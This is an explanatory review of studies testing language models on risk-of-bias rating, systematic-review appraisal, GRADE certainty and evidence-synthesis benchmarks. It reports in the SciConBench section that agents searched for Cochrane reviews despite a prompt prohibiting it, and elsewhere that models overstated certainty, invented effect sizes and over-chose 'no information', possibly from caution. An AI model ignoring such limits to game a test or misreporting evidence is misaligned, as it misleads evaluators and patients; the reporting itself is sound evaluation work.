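Gartlehner's team used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which Anthropic has since replaced. A newer model might leave the checker fewer mistakes to correct, but a checker who finds few mistakes may become less careful. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a protocol posted in June 2026, describes another comparison of extraction with and without a language model.

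## Judging the quality of trials and of finished reviews

A number extracted correctly from a trial report can still mislead if the trial was flawed. Reviewers therefore rate each trial's risk of bias. People who rely on reviews also rate the reviews, using checklists such as AMSTAR 2. Both tasks require judgement as well as careful reading, and experts often disagree on them.

### How RoB 2 turns answers into a rating

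RoB 2 applies to one result of a trial at a time, so the same trial can be at low risk of bias for deaths and at high risk for pain scores. The reviewer answers up to 22 signalling questions about how the trial was run, in five domains. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, a description of an interactive rating system, reproduce the full list. In shortened form, the questions are:

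| Domain | Questions | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 3 | Was the order of assignment random, and hidden from the people enrolling patients? Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem? |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | 7 | Did patients or staff know who received what? Did the trial itself cause departures from the plan that affected the outcome? Was the analysis appropriate? |
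| Missing outcome data | 4 | Are there results for nearly everyone? If not, could patients' outcomes explain why their data are missing? |
| Measurement of the outcome | 5 | Was the method suitable and the same in both groups? Could knowing the treatment have influenced the assessor? |
| Selection of the reported result | 3 | Did the analysis follow a plan made in advance? Did the authors probably pick this result from several? |

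The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information. Some questions depend on earlier ones. If nearly everyone has outcome data, for example, the reviewer skips the other three questions in that domain. A flow chart then converts the answers into low risk, some concerns or high risk. For randomisation it works like this, with "probably" answers treated as definite ones:

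| Assignment hidden? | Order random? | Suspicious differences at the start? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no information | No or no information | Low |
| Yes | Yes or no information | Yes | Some concerns |
| Yes | No | Any answer | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | No or no information | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | Yes | High |
| No | Any answer | Any answer | High |

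The overall rating is normally that of the worst domain, although reviewers can raise it to "high" when several domains are rated "some concerns". Reviewers can also override the ratings suggested by the flow charts if they have a good reason.

In the older RoB 1, the rater judges each of seven domains directly as low, unclear or high risk, without signalling questions or flow charts, and supports each judgement with a quotation or comment. RoB 1 has no standard overall rating, so researchers who want one have to define it. Some checklists are simpler, such as the PEDro scale, which physiotherapists use. The rater answers yes or no to items such as whether allocation was concealed, and adds up the points. Raters can agree on such items more easily, but a total score gives a serious flaw the same weight as a minor one.

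### One missing sentence

Chintalapati and colleagues include RoB 2 guidance in their prompt. If the only detail in a trial report is that patients were "randomly assigned", the guidance recommends answering "no information" to the question of whether the order of assignment was random. It allows "probably yes" if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and the journal had a strict word limit, and "probably no" if the same team used non-random methods in similar trials.

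One reviewer might look up the protocol, find that an independent pharmacy held the assignment list, and rate randomisation as low risk. Another might rely on the article alone, answer "no information" about concealment, and rate randomisation as "some concerns". The second reviewer can't rate the trial as low risk overall, even if the other four domains are all low risk.

ROBOTO2 first searches the article for the paragraphs most similar to the question. It sends them to a language model with the question and the guidance, and the model returns an answer and a reason. Ordinary software then applies the flow chart. The search is a weak point, because the passage that experts had marked was among its top three paragraphs only 46% of the time. So when the model answers "no information", it may not have received the relevant sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better in four of the five domains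 when it received the whole paper instead of three paragraphs.

Models also make mistakes when the trial report contains the information they need. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high tended to answer "some concerns" when a report lacked the words "allocation concealment". Cochrane reviewers had accepted phrases such as "centralized randomization". The reviewers were right on this point, because RoB 2's guidance counts central allocation as a way of concealing allocation.

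In the test by Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a sentence stating that an independent psychologist had generated the list with Excel's random number function, but then answered "no information" about the method. This mistake is harmless because the flow chart treats "yes" and "no information" the same way on that question, but the same mistake about concealment could change the rating.

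### Four models and 200 trials

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models between March and May 2025. They used 100 trials from Cochrane reviews with RoB 1 ratings and 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading journals with RoB 2 ratings. They gave the models the full articles, along with protocols when available, and used the published ratings as the reference standard. A second researcher then repeated every model rating in a new session to check each model's consistency.

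| Model | RoB 1: κ with people | RoB 1: κ with itself | RoB 2: κ with people | RoB 2: κ with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

For RoB 2, the 95% interval around every κ between a model and the published ratings includes zero, so no model clearly agreed with those ratings more than chance would explain. The models' inconsistency partly explains this, because a model that changes its rating from one run to the next can't agree reliably with anyone. Nyrhi and colleagues point out that trained people reach a κ of only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2. But that figure is for individual raters, while a published rating is usually a consensus, which should be more stable.

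The gap between the two tools is hard to interpret because the RoB 1 and RoB 2 ratings cover different trials in different fields. The RoB 2 ratings also come from a few teams. The paper lists six meta-analyses as their source, but the ratings cover more than 60 trials, so some meta-analyses must have supplied more than the planned maximum of ten.

The published percentages imply that people had rated 20 of the 100 RoB 2 trials high risk. They also give the number of high-risk trials each model found and its false alarms:

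| Model | High-risk trials found (of 20) | Other trials rated high (of 80) | Share of trials with any concern that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 11 | 18 | 96% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 10 | 16 | 98% |
| Grok 3 | 4 | 9 | 94% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 47% |

Nyrhi's team conclude that the models were too strict. This fits the first three, which rated most trials as having at least some concerns, but Gemini seems to have been too lenient. It found only one of the 20 high-risk trials and flagged fewer than half of the trials with any concern. Its κ was still the highest of the four, so these κ values are a poor guide to a model's usefulness.

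None of the models retrieved a missing protocol, even when the prompt told them to and they had correctly identified the trial's registration number. This may be because the team used the chat websites with no additional features enabled. If web search was one of those features, the models had no way to retrieve anything.

Missing protocols explain only part of the disagreement. For trials without a protocol, the team replaced the model's rating for selective reporting with the published one. Agreement in that domain rose to a κ of up to 0.96, though some of the rise was inevitable because the published ratings were also the reference standard. For the overall rating, κ was still only 0.05 for o3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek. The models had also found concerns in other domains, and a concern in any one domain keeps a trial from being rated low risk.

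### Why small errors make a model look strict

Because the worst domain decides a trial's overall rating, false alarms tend to be more common in the overall rating than in any single domain. Suppose a trial is at low risk in all five domains, and a model wrongly raises a concern in 10% of domains. If these errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the model would wrongly flag 41% of such trials.

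Lai, Lin and Liu had o3-mini-high rate the risk of bias in 29 trials from Cochrane reviews twice, between December 2024 and February 2025. They counted "some concerns" and "high" as one category. In individual domains, the model missed about four in ten of the problems that the Cochrane reviewers had found, but in the overall ratings it missed only one problem trial and made nine false alarms.

The model's accuracy was 73% of domain ratings in the first run and 76% in the second. Rating every domain low risk would have scored 79%, because the Cochrane reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains that way. That approach would have found none of the 31 domains with problems, whereas the model found 19 in one run and 17 in the other. Accuracy figures for risk of bias should therefore be reported with the share of low-risk ratings.

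ROBOTO2 was also stricter than its human annotators. Two annotators used it, with GPT-3.5 as the model, to rate 276 trials in children, and they rated 47 high risk. Without their corrections, the system would have rated 101 high risk. The true gap may be wider, since the annotators saw the model's answers and may have moved towards them. Chintalapati and colleagues found that stronger models also chose "no information" too often. They suggest that safety training may have made the models cautious, but they did not test this.

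Models can also be too lenient. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o in February 2025 on 75 trials from Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1. The model agreed with the reviewers' overall rating for 51% of trials, compared with 37% expected by chance (κ 0.22). Of the 53 trials that the reviewers had rated high risk, it rated only 28 as high risk and 12 as low risk. It rated just two of the other 22 trials as high risk.

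The model received only the methods section of each report, which may explain its leniency. The number of patients who dropped out usually appears in the results, and evidence of selective reporting is often in a protocol or registry. Agreement was much better, at 79% (κ 0.54), on randomisation, which the methods section does describe.

The prompt was also flawed, because it let the model mark a domain as "insufficient information" but mentioned only low, unclear and high in its rule for the overall rating. Read literally, the rule would make a trial high risk if one domain had insufficient information and all the others were low. ChatGPT probably didn't apply the rule that way, as it rated 24 of the 75 trials low risk.

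### Leaving the flow chart to software

Once a model has answered the signalling questions, a few lines of code can apply the flow chart without error, so the model doesn't need to work out the rating itself. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers matched their panel's on 83% of the signalling questions. When the model rated the domains itself, it sometimes didn't follow the flow chart and gave a rating of "some concerns" instead. Calculating the ratings from the model's answers in a spreadsheet raised accuracy in the "measurement of the outcome" domain from 76% to 85%.

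In trials where the question was the effect of sticking to the treatment, the spreadsheet raised accuracy on deviations from 55% to 95%. But the panel had rated 19 of these 20 trials high risk in that domain, so a program that rated every trial high risk would also have scored 95%. In trials about the effect of assignment, where ratings varied more, the spreadsheet raised accuracy on deviations only from 65% to 67.5% and left accuracy on the overall rating at 65%.

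Newer models still have trouble following the flow charts. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, a separate group, built a test called LogiMed-RoB from 626 RoB 2 assessments of 201 trials. Instead of comparing the models with experts, this part of the test checks whether each model's ratings follow from its own answers. These are the results for five of the ten models:

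| Model | Right questions skipped or answered | Domain ratings that follow from the answers | Overall rating equal to the worst domain | Everything consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0% |

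The drop in the last column, which the paper calls "catastrophic", comes mostly from multiplying the rates for the five domains. Gemini's ratings followed from its answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time, which multiply to 47%, close to the published result. Most of the loss comes from the 58% for deviations, the domain with the most questions and branches. Calculating the ratings in code would remove these inconsistencies, and according to the paper, doing so raised accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model.

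A model can also be consistent but wrong, if it misreads a trial and then applies the flow chart correctly. The test may penalise some legitimate ratings, because it doesn't allow for a reviewer overriding the flow chart or raising the overall rating when several domains have some concerns.

Another part of LogiMed-RoB covers RoB 1 and compares each model's supporting quotation with the one experts chose. Even when the two quotations nearly matched, the models' ratings differed from the experts' in 19% to 40% of cases, so finding the right sentence is only part of the task. Lai, Lin and Liu reached a similar conclusion because their model's facts were right in 55 of its 74 disagreements with the Cochrane reviewers.

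The paper also reports that 32% to 48% of all ratings were "blind guesses", meaning correct ratings with a quotation that didn't closely match the experts'. That label is too harsh, because another sentence in the article may support the same rating equally well. The figure also depends heavily on how closely the quotations must match. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 3% with the loosest requirement and 47% with the strictest.

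### Why a 2023 test found much higher accuracy

Early results looked much better. In *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lai, Ge and colleagues, 2024), the versions of ChatGPT and Claude available in autumn 2023 rated 30 trials with 84.5% and 89.5% accuracy. Later models have scored lower, mainly because the tests were harder.

The 2023 test used McMaster University's modified version of RoB 1, which has no "unclear" category and offers four answers, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". The team merged these into two for scoring, so a model's "probably yes" counted as correct when the experts had answered "definitely yes". RoB 2 has three ratings, and confusing "low" with "some concerns" usually counts as an error.

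Five of the tool's ten items also concern blinding: of patients, clinicians, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts. Trial reports often cover all five in one phrase, such as "double-blind", so a model that interprets this phrase correctly can get several items right. Both models averaged 93% on these items, but on the other five ChatGPT averaged 76% and Claude 86%. ChatGPT found only about one in six of the problems with missing data.

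The reference standard also favoured the model, because the senior experts who rated the 30 test trials had set the criteria for the prompt. The team had refined the prompt on five trials until its output matched the experts' ratings. Lai, Lin and Liu built on this prompt, but they used RoB 2 and compared their model with outside reviewers from 11 Cochrane reviews.

The 2023 models also made the opposite mistake when reports left out details of randomisation. Their instructions were to answer "probably no" if a report didn't describe how the random order was generated. In 30 of their 38 errors on this item, the models correctly stated that the details were missing but still answered "probably yes". Lai, Ge and colleagues think the word "random" in the report caused these errors. A reader can easily catch this kind of error, but only by reading the model's reason as well as its rating.

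### What AMSTAR 2 and PRISMA demand

People who write guidelines, or who summarise several reviews at once, also need to judge finished reviews. *AMSTAR 2* covers reviews of treatments, whether they include randomised trials, other studies or both. Its items, seven of them critical, ask whether the reviewers did the following:

| Item | Requirement | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Based the question and eligibility criteria on PICO | |
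| 2 | Wrote a protocol beforehand and justified any departures from it | Yes |
| 3 | Explained which study designs they included | |
| 4 | Searched the literature comprehensively | Yes |
| 5 | Had two people select the studies | |
| 6 | Had two people extract the data | |
| 7 | Listed the excluded studies and justified each exclusion | Yes |
| 8 | Described the included studies in adequate detail | |
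| 9 | Assessed the studies' risk of bias with a satisfactory method | Yes |
| 10 | Reported who funded the included studies | |
| 11 | Combined the results with appropriate statistics | Yes |
| 12 | Assessed how risk of bias might affect the pooled result | |
| 13 | Took risk of bias into account when interpreting the results | Yes |
| 14 | Explained differences between study results | |
| 15 | Investigated publication bias and discussed its likely effect | Yes |
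| 16 | Reported their own funding and conflicts of interest | |

Confidence in the review is high if it has no critical flaws and at most one non-critical weakness. It is moderate with several non-critical weaknesses, low with one critical flaw and critically low with more than one. A single misreading can therefore lower the rating of an otherwise perfect review from high to low. This happens if the review's only list of excluded studies is in an online appendix and the model receives just the main article.

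PRISMA 2020 is a checklist for reporting, so it covers what the authors of a review wrote down rather than how well they did the work. Its 27 items follow the order of an article:

| Items | Part of the article | What the authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Title and abstract | That this is a systematic review, with a structured summary |
| 3–4 | Introduction | Why the review is needed and what question it addresses |
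| 5–10 | Methods | Eligibility criteria, sources, full search strategies, how they selected studies and collected data, and which data they sought |
| 11–15 | Methods | How they assessed risk of bias, expressed effects, combined results, looked for missing results and rated certainty |
| 16–22 | Results | The flow of studies, their characteristics, risk of bias and results, the pooled results, signs of missing results, and certainty |
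| 23 | Discussion | Interpretation, limitations and implications |
| 24–27 | Other information | Registration and protocol, funding, competing interests, and access to data and code |

A review meets item 14 of PRISMA by describing any method its authors used to look for missing results, even a poor one, whereas item 15 of AMSTAR 2 requires an adequate investigation. Even so, few reviews meet every PRISMA item. None of the 131 reviews in *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review*, a study of emergency medicine journals, did so. The reviews met almost all the requirements for the introduction, but only 62% of those for the methods.

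### Where models match people on checklists

Models do best on items that a rater can answer by finding a statement in the paper. In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 rated papers with four tools. The researchers scored the difference between the models and people on an index where lower values mean closer agreement. The index was 0.17 for PEDro and 0.25 for CASP, both checklists with clearly defined answers, but averaged 0.42 over all four tools. If each tool counted equally, the other two, AMSTAR 2 and RoB 2, averaged about 0.63.

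Newer models show the same pattern on a related checklist. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* applies STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies, to 17 rheumatology papers. ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items but less on complex items about methods, where AC1 was negative for some pairs of raters. Agreement among all raters, human and model, was 85% overall, but this average includes the easy items.

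By analogy, a model should be fairly reliable at judging whether a review reports its funding (AMSTAR 2 item 16) and less reliable at judging whether the reviewers explained differences between study results (item 14). Perry's team found that people also agree least on item 14, so the hardest items have the least reliable reference standard.

*Can Agents Judge Systematic Reviews Like Humans?* (Mushtaq, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 27 GPT-4.1 agents, one for each PRISMA item. The team gave each item its own agent because agents that handled several items at once behaved unpredictably. Each agent reads the review and scores its item from 0 (not addressed) to 5 (thoroughly addressed), with comments. A coordinating agent distributes the work and can reassign an item if the output is poor. The system takes 15 to 20 minutes to assess a review.

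Mushtaq and colleagues report 84% agreement with three experts. They took the average distance between the agents' and the experts' scores, divided it by 5 and subtracted the result from 100%. The figure therefore means that the agents were off by 0.8 points on average, not that 84% of the scores matched. If the experts had given a third of the items 3 points, a third 4 and a third 5, a program that gave every item 4 points would reach 87% agreement.

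The test also included only five reviews, one of them medical. The published agreement for individual sections ranges from 81% to 97% and is above 84% for three of the five sections mentioned, so it isn't clear how the team calculated the overall figure. The design may still work, but the test is too weak to show that 27 agents do better than one good prompt.

Researchers have nonetheless begun to use models for this task in published work. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, a review of other reviews, used Claude Sonnet 4 to extract the data and make the AMSTAR 2 ratings in a single step. This saves time, but if the model misreads an article, the mistake can affect both the data and the rating meant to help readers judge how far to trust them.

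### Accepting answers on which a person and a model agree

A review team could have one person and one model rate every trial, accept the ratings on which they agree, and send the rest to a second person. Rose and colleagues calculated how much work this would save. If two people rate every trial and agree on 81%, with a third person settling the rest, each trial takes an average of 2.19 human assessments. If one person and a model agree on 51%, each trial takes an average of 1.49. Rose's team did not test whether the accepted ratings would be right.

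A simple calculation suggests that they could be, under favourable conditions. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that people are right 80% of the time and the model 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Person and model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 64% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 4% |
| Disagree, so another person decides | 38% | 32% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 90% | 94% |
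| Final accuracy, if the other person is right 80% of the time | 86% | 90% |
| Human assessments per item | 1.38 | 2.32 |

The person and the model together are more accurate than one person alone, and almost as accurate as two people, with 60% of the work. The advantage shrinks if the person and the model make the same mistakes. If the model is also wrong on half of the items the person gets wrong, the accuracy of the accepted answers falls from 90% to 86%. The disputed items are probably harder than average, so the person who settles them may be right less than 80% of the time.

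The person also has to answer before seeing the model's rating. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, show what can happen when the person sees the rating first. They trained a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, on 4,321 RoB 1 ratings from published reviews to make TRoB-1. Two clinicians then used it separately to make 161 ratings of 24 new trials. They selected the relevant passage, saw the model's rating with a quotation and an explanation, and corrected the rating where they thought it was wrong. The reference standard came from two other reviewers, who had agreed on 93% of the ratings before discussing the rest.

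| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings that were right | 119 (74%) | 118 (73%) |
| Wrong ratings that the clinician corrected | 13 of 42 | 18 of 43 |
| Right ratings after checking | 132 (82%) | 136 (84%) |

Checking helped, and neither clinician changed a right rating to a wrong one. But each left more than half of the model's errors in place. If they changed no other ratings, about 80% of the ratings the first clinician accepted were right, and 83% of those the second accepted. Both figures are well below the 90% in the calculation. The clinicians may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged these trials differently from the reference reviewers. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the clinicians never rated the trials without the model.

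## Pooling results, rating certainty and reaching a conclusion

After extracting the data and rating each trial's risk of bias, a team has to pool the results, rate their certainty and write a conclusion. Software can do the arithmetic without error, but the choices before the calculation and the interpretation afterwards are harder.

### Pooling with code

A language model generates its answer one piece at a time, so it can make a mistake in a long sum and give a different total on the next run. Having the model write and run a short program is safer. The program reads the extracted table, calculates each trial's effect and standard error, passes them to a statistics package and prints the pooled effect with its interval. If the program crashes, the model can read the error message and correct the code. Developers can also write the program themselves and let the model choose only the settings,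 such as the outcome and the time point. Either way, a reviewer can read the program and rerun it to get the same number.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which Reason and colleagues had a language model extract numbers from abstracts and write the code to pool them. The results were promising, but the test covered only four cases.

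A program can run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. Suppose two equally precise trials report risk ratios of 0.5 and 2. The treatment group had half the control group's risk in one trial and double in the other, so the pooled ratio should be 1. A program that averages the ratios instead of their logarithms gives 1.25, which looks like a 25% increase in risk. Other typical mistakes are combining scores from scales on which high scores mean opposite things, and counting a placebo group twice when a trial compared two doses with it. Reviewers can catch many of these mistakes by first running the program on a published meta-analysis and comparing the results.

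### Choices behind a pooled result

*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists decisions that a reviewer still has to specify or check when a model helps to rate certainty. They include the PICO question, the choice between a fixed-effect and a random-effects analysis, the subgroups to examine, the source for patients' baseline risk, and the size of effect that matters. Guyatt helped develop GRADE and belongs to a group that is building a tool to help rate certainty with a model.

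Some of these choices make little difference in a given review. For the three painkiller trials in the pooling example, a random-effects analysis changes the result from −1.35 to −1.39. The baseline risk can matter much more. With a risk ratio of 0.10, stockings prevent 9 clots per 1,000 passengers if the baseline risk is 10 per 1,000, and 27 if it is 30 per 1,000.

The certainty rating for the same result can change depending on how large an effect has to be to matter. The 95% interval for the painkiller runs from −2.19 to −0.51. If the question is whether the drug reduces pain at all, the whole interval is below zero, and reviewers have no clear reason to lower the certainty for imprecision. But if patients only notice a difference of at least one point, and the question is whether the drug achieves that, the interval includes effects too small to notice, so reviewers would normally lower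 the rating from high to moderate. The threshold belongs in the protocol, because a person or model that sets it after seeing the results can choose it to produce a particular rating.

### Applying the five GRADE reasons

Each reason for lowering certainty combines something that software can calculate, or at least look up, with something that a person or a model has to judge:

| Reason | What software can supply | What remains to be judged |
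|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The share of the weight that comes from high-risk trials | Whether those trials dominate the result, and whether their flaws could explain it |
| Inconsistency | I², a measure of how much the results vary beyond chance | Whether the differences matter to patients, and whether a subgroup explains them |
| Imprecision | The interval and the number of patients | How large an effect has to be to matter |
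| Indirectness | The PICO of each trial next to that of the review | Whether the results apply to other patients, doses or outcomes |
| Publication bias | Whether small trials show larger effects, and which registered trials have no results | Whether missing results are the likely explanation |

I² comes from the same weights as the pooled effect:

Q = Σwᵢ(Yᵢ − pooled effect)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or 0 if this is negative

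Here k is the number of trials. For the three painkiller trials, Q is 2.12 and I² is 6%, so their results vary little more than chance would explain. Even when I² is high, the trials can all show a benefit large enough to matter.

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a tool that seems to follow a fixed algorithm rather than use a language model. URSE applied an adapted version of GRADE to 115 Cochrane reviews and agreed with human raters on 63.2% of the ratings (κ 0.44), about the same κ as the best result for Hartling's two human raters. It did well on the parts that are easy to calculate, with an accuracy of 97% for imprecision, which it judged by the number of participants, and 90% for inconsistency, which it judged by I². Its accuracy was 98% for the quality of the review on AMSTAR, which is not one of GRADE's five reasons, but only 73% for risk of bias. If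 the errors were independent and each one changed the final rating, these four figures would give an overall agreement of 62%, close to the published 63.2%. Most of the disagreement may therefore come from risk of bias.

Guyatt expects AI to make certainty ratings much easier, but only with substantial input from someone who understands GRADE well. This is an expert's opinion based on unfinished work, and the article gives no test results. The tests described next give some evidence on how language models handle certainty, because a good conclusion has to reflect the certainty of the evidence.

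### Reaching a conclusion from studies supplied in advance

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence to test only the last step of a review. They turned 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024 into multiple-choice questions, such as whether closing an opening in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drug treatment does. The model receives the studies behind each finding and chooses from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". It scores a point only if its choice matches the review's finding.

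The team tested 24 models in spring 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best, but it matched the review's conclusion in only 62.4% of cases (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), even though it didn't have to search, screen or extract anything into a table. GPT-4.1 followed with 60.4%. Random guessing would score 20%. Models with more than 70 billion parameters did little better than models with 70 billion, and versions with extra medical training usually did worse than the originals.

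The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They were also more accurate on findings with higher GRADE certainty. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models weren't sceptical enough of weak studies. A second prompt, which told the models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade the evidence, did not solve the problem.

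Lack of scepticism is a plausible explanation, but probably not the only one. For 215 of the 329 articles, the models received only the abstract, which often doesn't mention the flaws that led the reviewers to lower the certainty. The boundary between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" also depends on how the reviewers worded their finding.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. This result is weaker than it looks because the team used DeepSeek V3 itself to measure agreement, giving it one study at a time and checking whether its answer matched the review's. When a question has only one study, this check is nearly the same as the test itself, so DeepSeek's misreadings lower both the measured agreement and its score.

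### Memorisation, leakage and the clean room

A model that read a review during training can give the right conclusion without working it out from the studies. All the reviews in MedEvidence came out before the newest models tested, so this memorisation may have raised some of the scores. Evaluators can avoid much of it by using reviews published after a model's training data ends.

An agent with a search engine can also find the review and press reports about it during the test. Using recent reviews does not prevent this leakage. A clean-room test tries to prevent it by hiding the review from the agent's search results.

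Whether leakage is a problem depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works can rely on an agent that finds the current Cochrane review and reports it faithfully. But a team writing the first review of a question needs an agent that can reach a sound conclusion without an existing review, and a high score on the doctor's task is only weak evidence that an agent can do this.

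### SciConBench: answers as lists of facts

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested agents with and without a clean room. Their benchmark, SciConBench, has more than 9,000 questions, which a language model wrote from the stated objectives of Cochrane reviews. The main test used the 268 reviews published after the training cutoffs of all the original models. Agents could search Google, open web pages and search the text of scientific papers, and then had to write a one-paragraph conclusion.

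A model splits this conclusion into single facts, and another model labels each one as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. The second model also checks which facts in the review authors' own conclusion the agent covered. The scores are:

precision = share of the agent's facts supported × (1 − share contradicted)

recall = share of the authors' facts covered

Suppose that an agent writes 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts 3, and that the agent covers 4 of the authors' 10 facts. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.42. The 12 facts that are neither supported nor contradicted lower the precision even if they are true.

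In the clean room, a filter removes search results from Cochrane's websites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, and anything published after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. These are the F1 scores for six of the eight systems, which the team tested in the first half of 2026:

| System | No search | Review can be found | Review hidden |
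|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Hiding the review lowered every score, and the F1 of the best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, fell by a third. The prompt prohibited using Cochrane reviews, but Jung and colleagues saw the agents look for them anyway.

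The clean-room scores look even weaker next to the first column, where GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without searching. That is practically the same as the best agent in the clean room, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse when it could search with the review hidden. It can't have memorised these reviews, but its training data may have included the older trials or an earlier version of the review. Searching for the evidence seems to have added little to what it had already learned.

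Progress among newer models is uneven. In September 2026 the team ran seven of them in the clean room on 185 reviews published since July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5 (0.312), scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier 0.337 because the questions are different. Some of the reviews may also have been published before the newer models' training data ended.

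### What the agents got wrong

An answer can have a low F1 on SciConBench without being mostly false. In the clean room, the review supported 45% of the facts that o3-deep-research wrote and contradicted 6%. It neither supported nor contradicted the other 49%, many of which may be true details that the review's summary omits. The agent's conclusions had 30 facts on average, compared with about 10 in the authors' conclusions. With 30 facts and a 6% chance of contradiction for each, it is to be expected that as many as 73% of the agent's conclusions contained at least one contradiction.

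Some of the errors would matter to a patient. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent heart disease. The Cochrane review had found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with evidence of low to very low certainty.

Other examples are less clear. O3-deep-research reported that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain, while the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as a reversed effect, but both statements could be true, because the first covers only one type of surgery.

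The team also read 20 logs of the agents' work. They found errors in how the agents combined the evidence in 18 logs and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. A better search engine would not fix the errors in combining evidence. For example, some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment worked, even after they had found the Cochrane review. Others gave precise effect sizes that weren't in any of their sources.

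### EvidenceAgentBench: answers marked on a points scale

Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, marks answers more like an exam. The test has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models, all running on one laptop, searched PubMed and Europe PMC, another free database, and could read only abstracts. Another local model then checked each answer against a list of criteria:

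| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 3 |
| Size of the effect, with its interval | 2 |
| GRADE certainty within one level of the review's | 2 |
| Wording that matches the certainty | 1 |
| A reason for the lowered certainty, where the abstract gives one | 1 |
| At least two relevant sources found during the search | 2 |
| Harms, or a second outcome | 1 |
| Citing a source that the agent never retrieved | −6 |
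| Citing an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Claiming far too much certainty | −3 |
| Advising a specific patient | −3 |
| Refusing to answer | −2 |

The score is the total divided by the positive points available, with a minimum of 0. An answer with everything right except the wording gets 11 of 12 points, or 0.92.

In October 2026, Gumus ran all 65 questions three times with the review available, and 40 of them once in a clean room. In the clean room, the agents could not see any Cochrane reviews and could find only records published before the reviewers searched.

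| Agent | Review can be found | Review hidden | Questions answered with review hidden | Score on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 0.895 | 0.432 | 27 of 40 | 0.640 |
| nemotron-3.5-super | 0.888 | 0.570 | 39 of 40 | 0.584 |
| qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 0.434 | 31 of 40 | 0.560 |
| ornith-1.5 | 0.839 | 0.320 | 20 of 40 | 0.621 |

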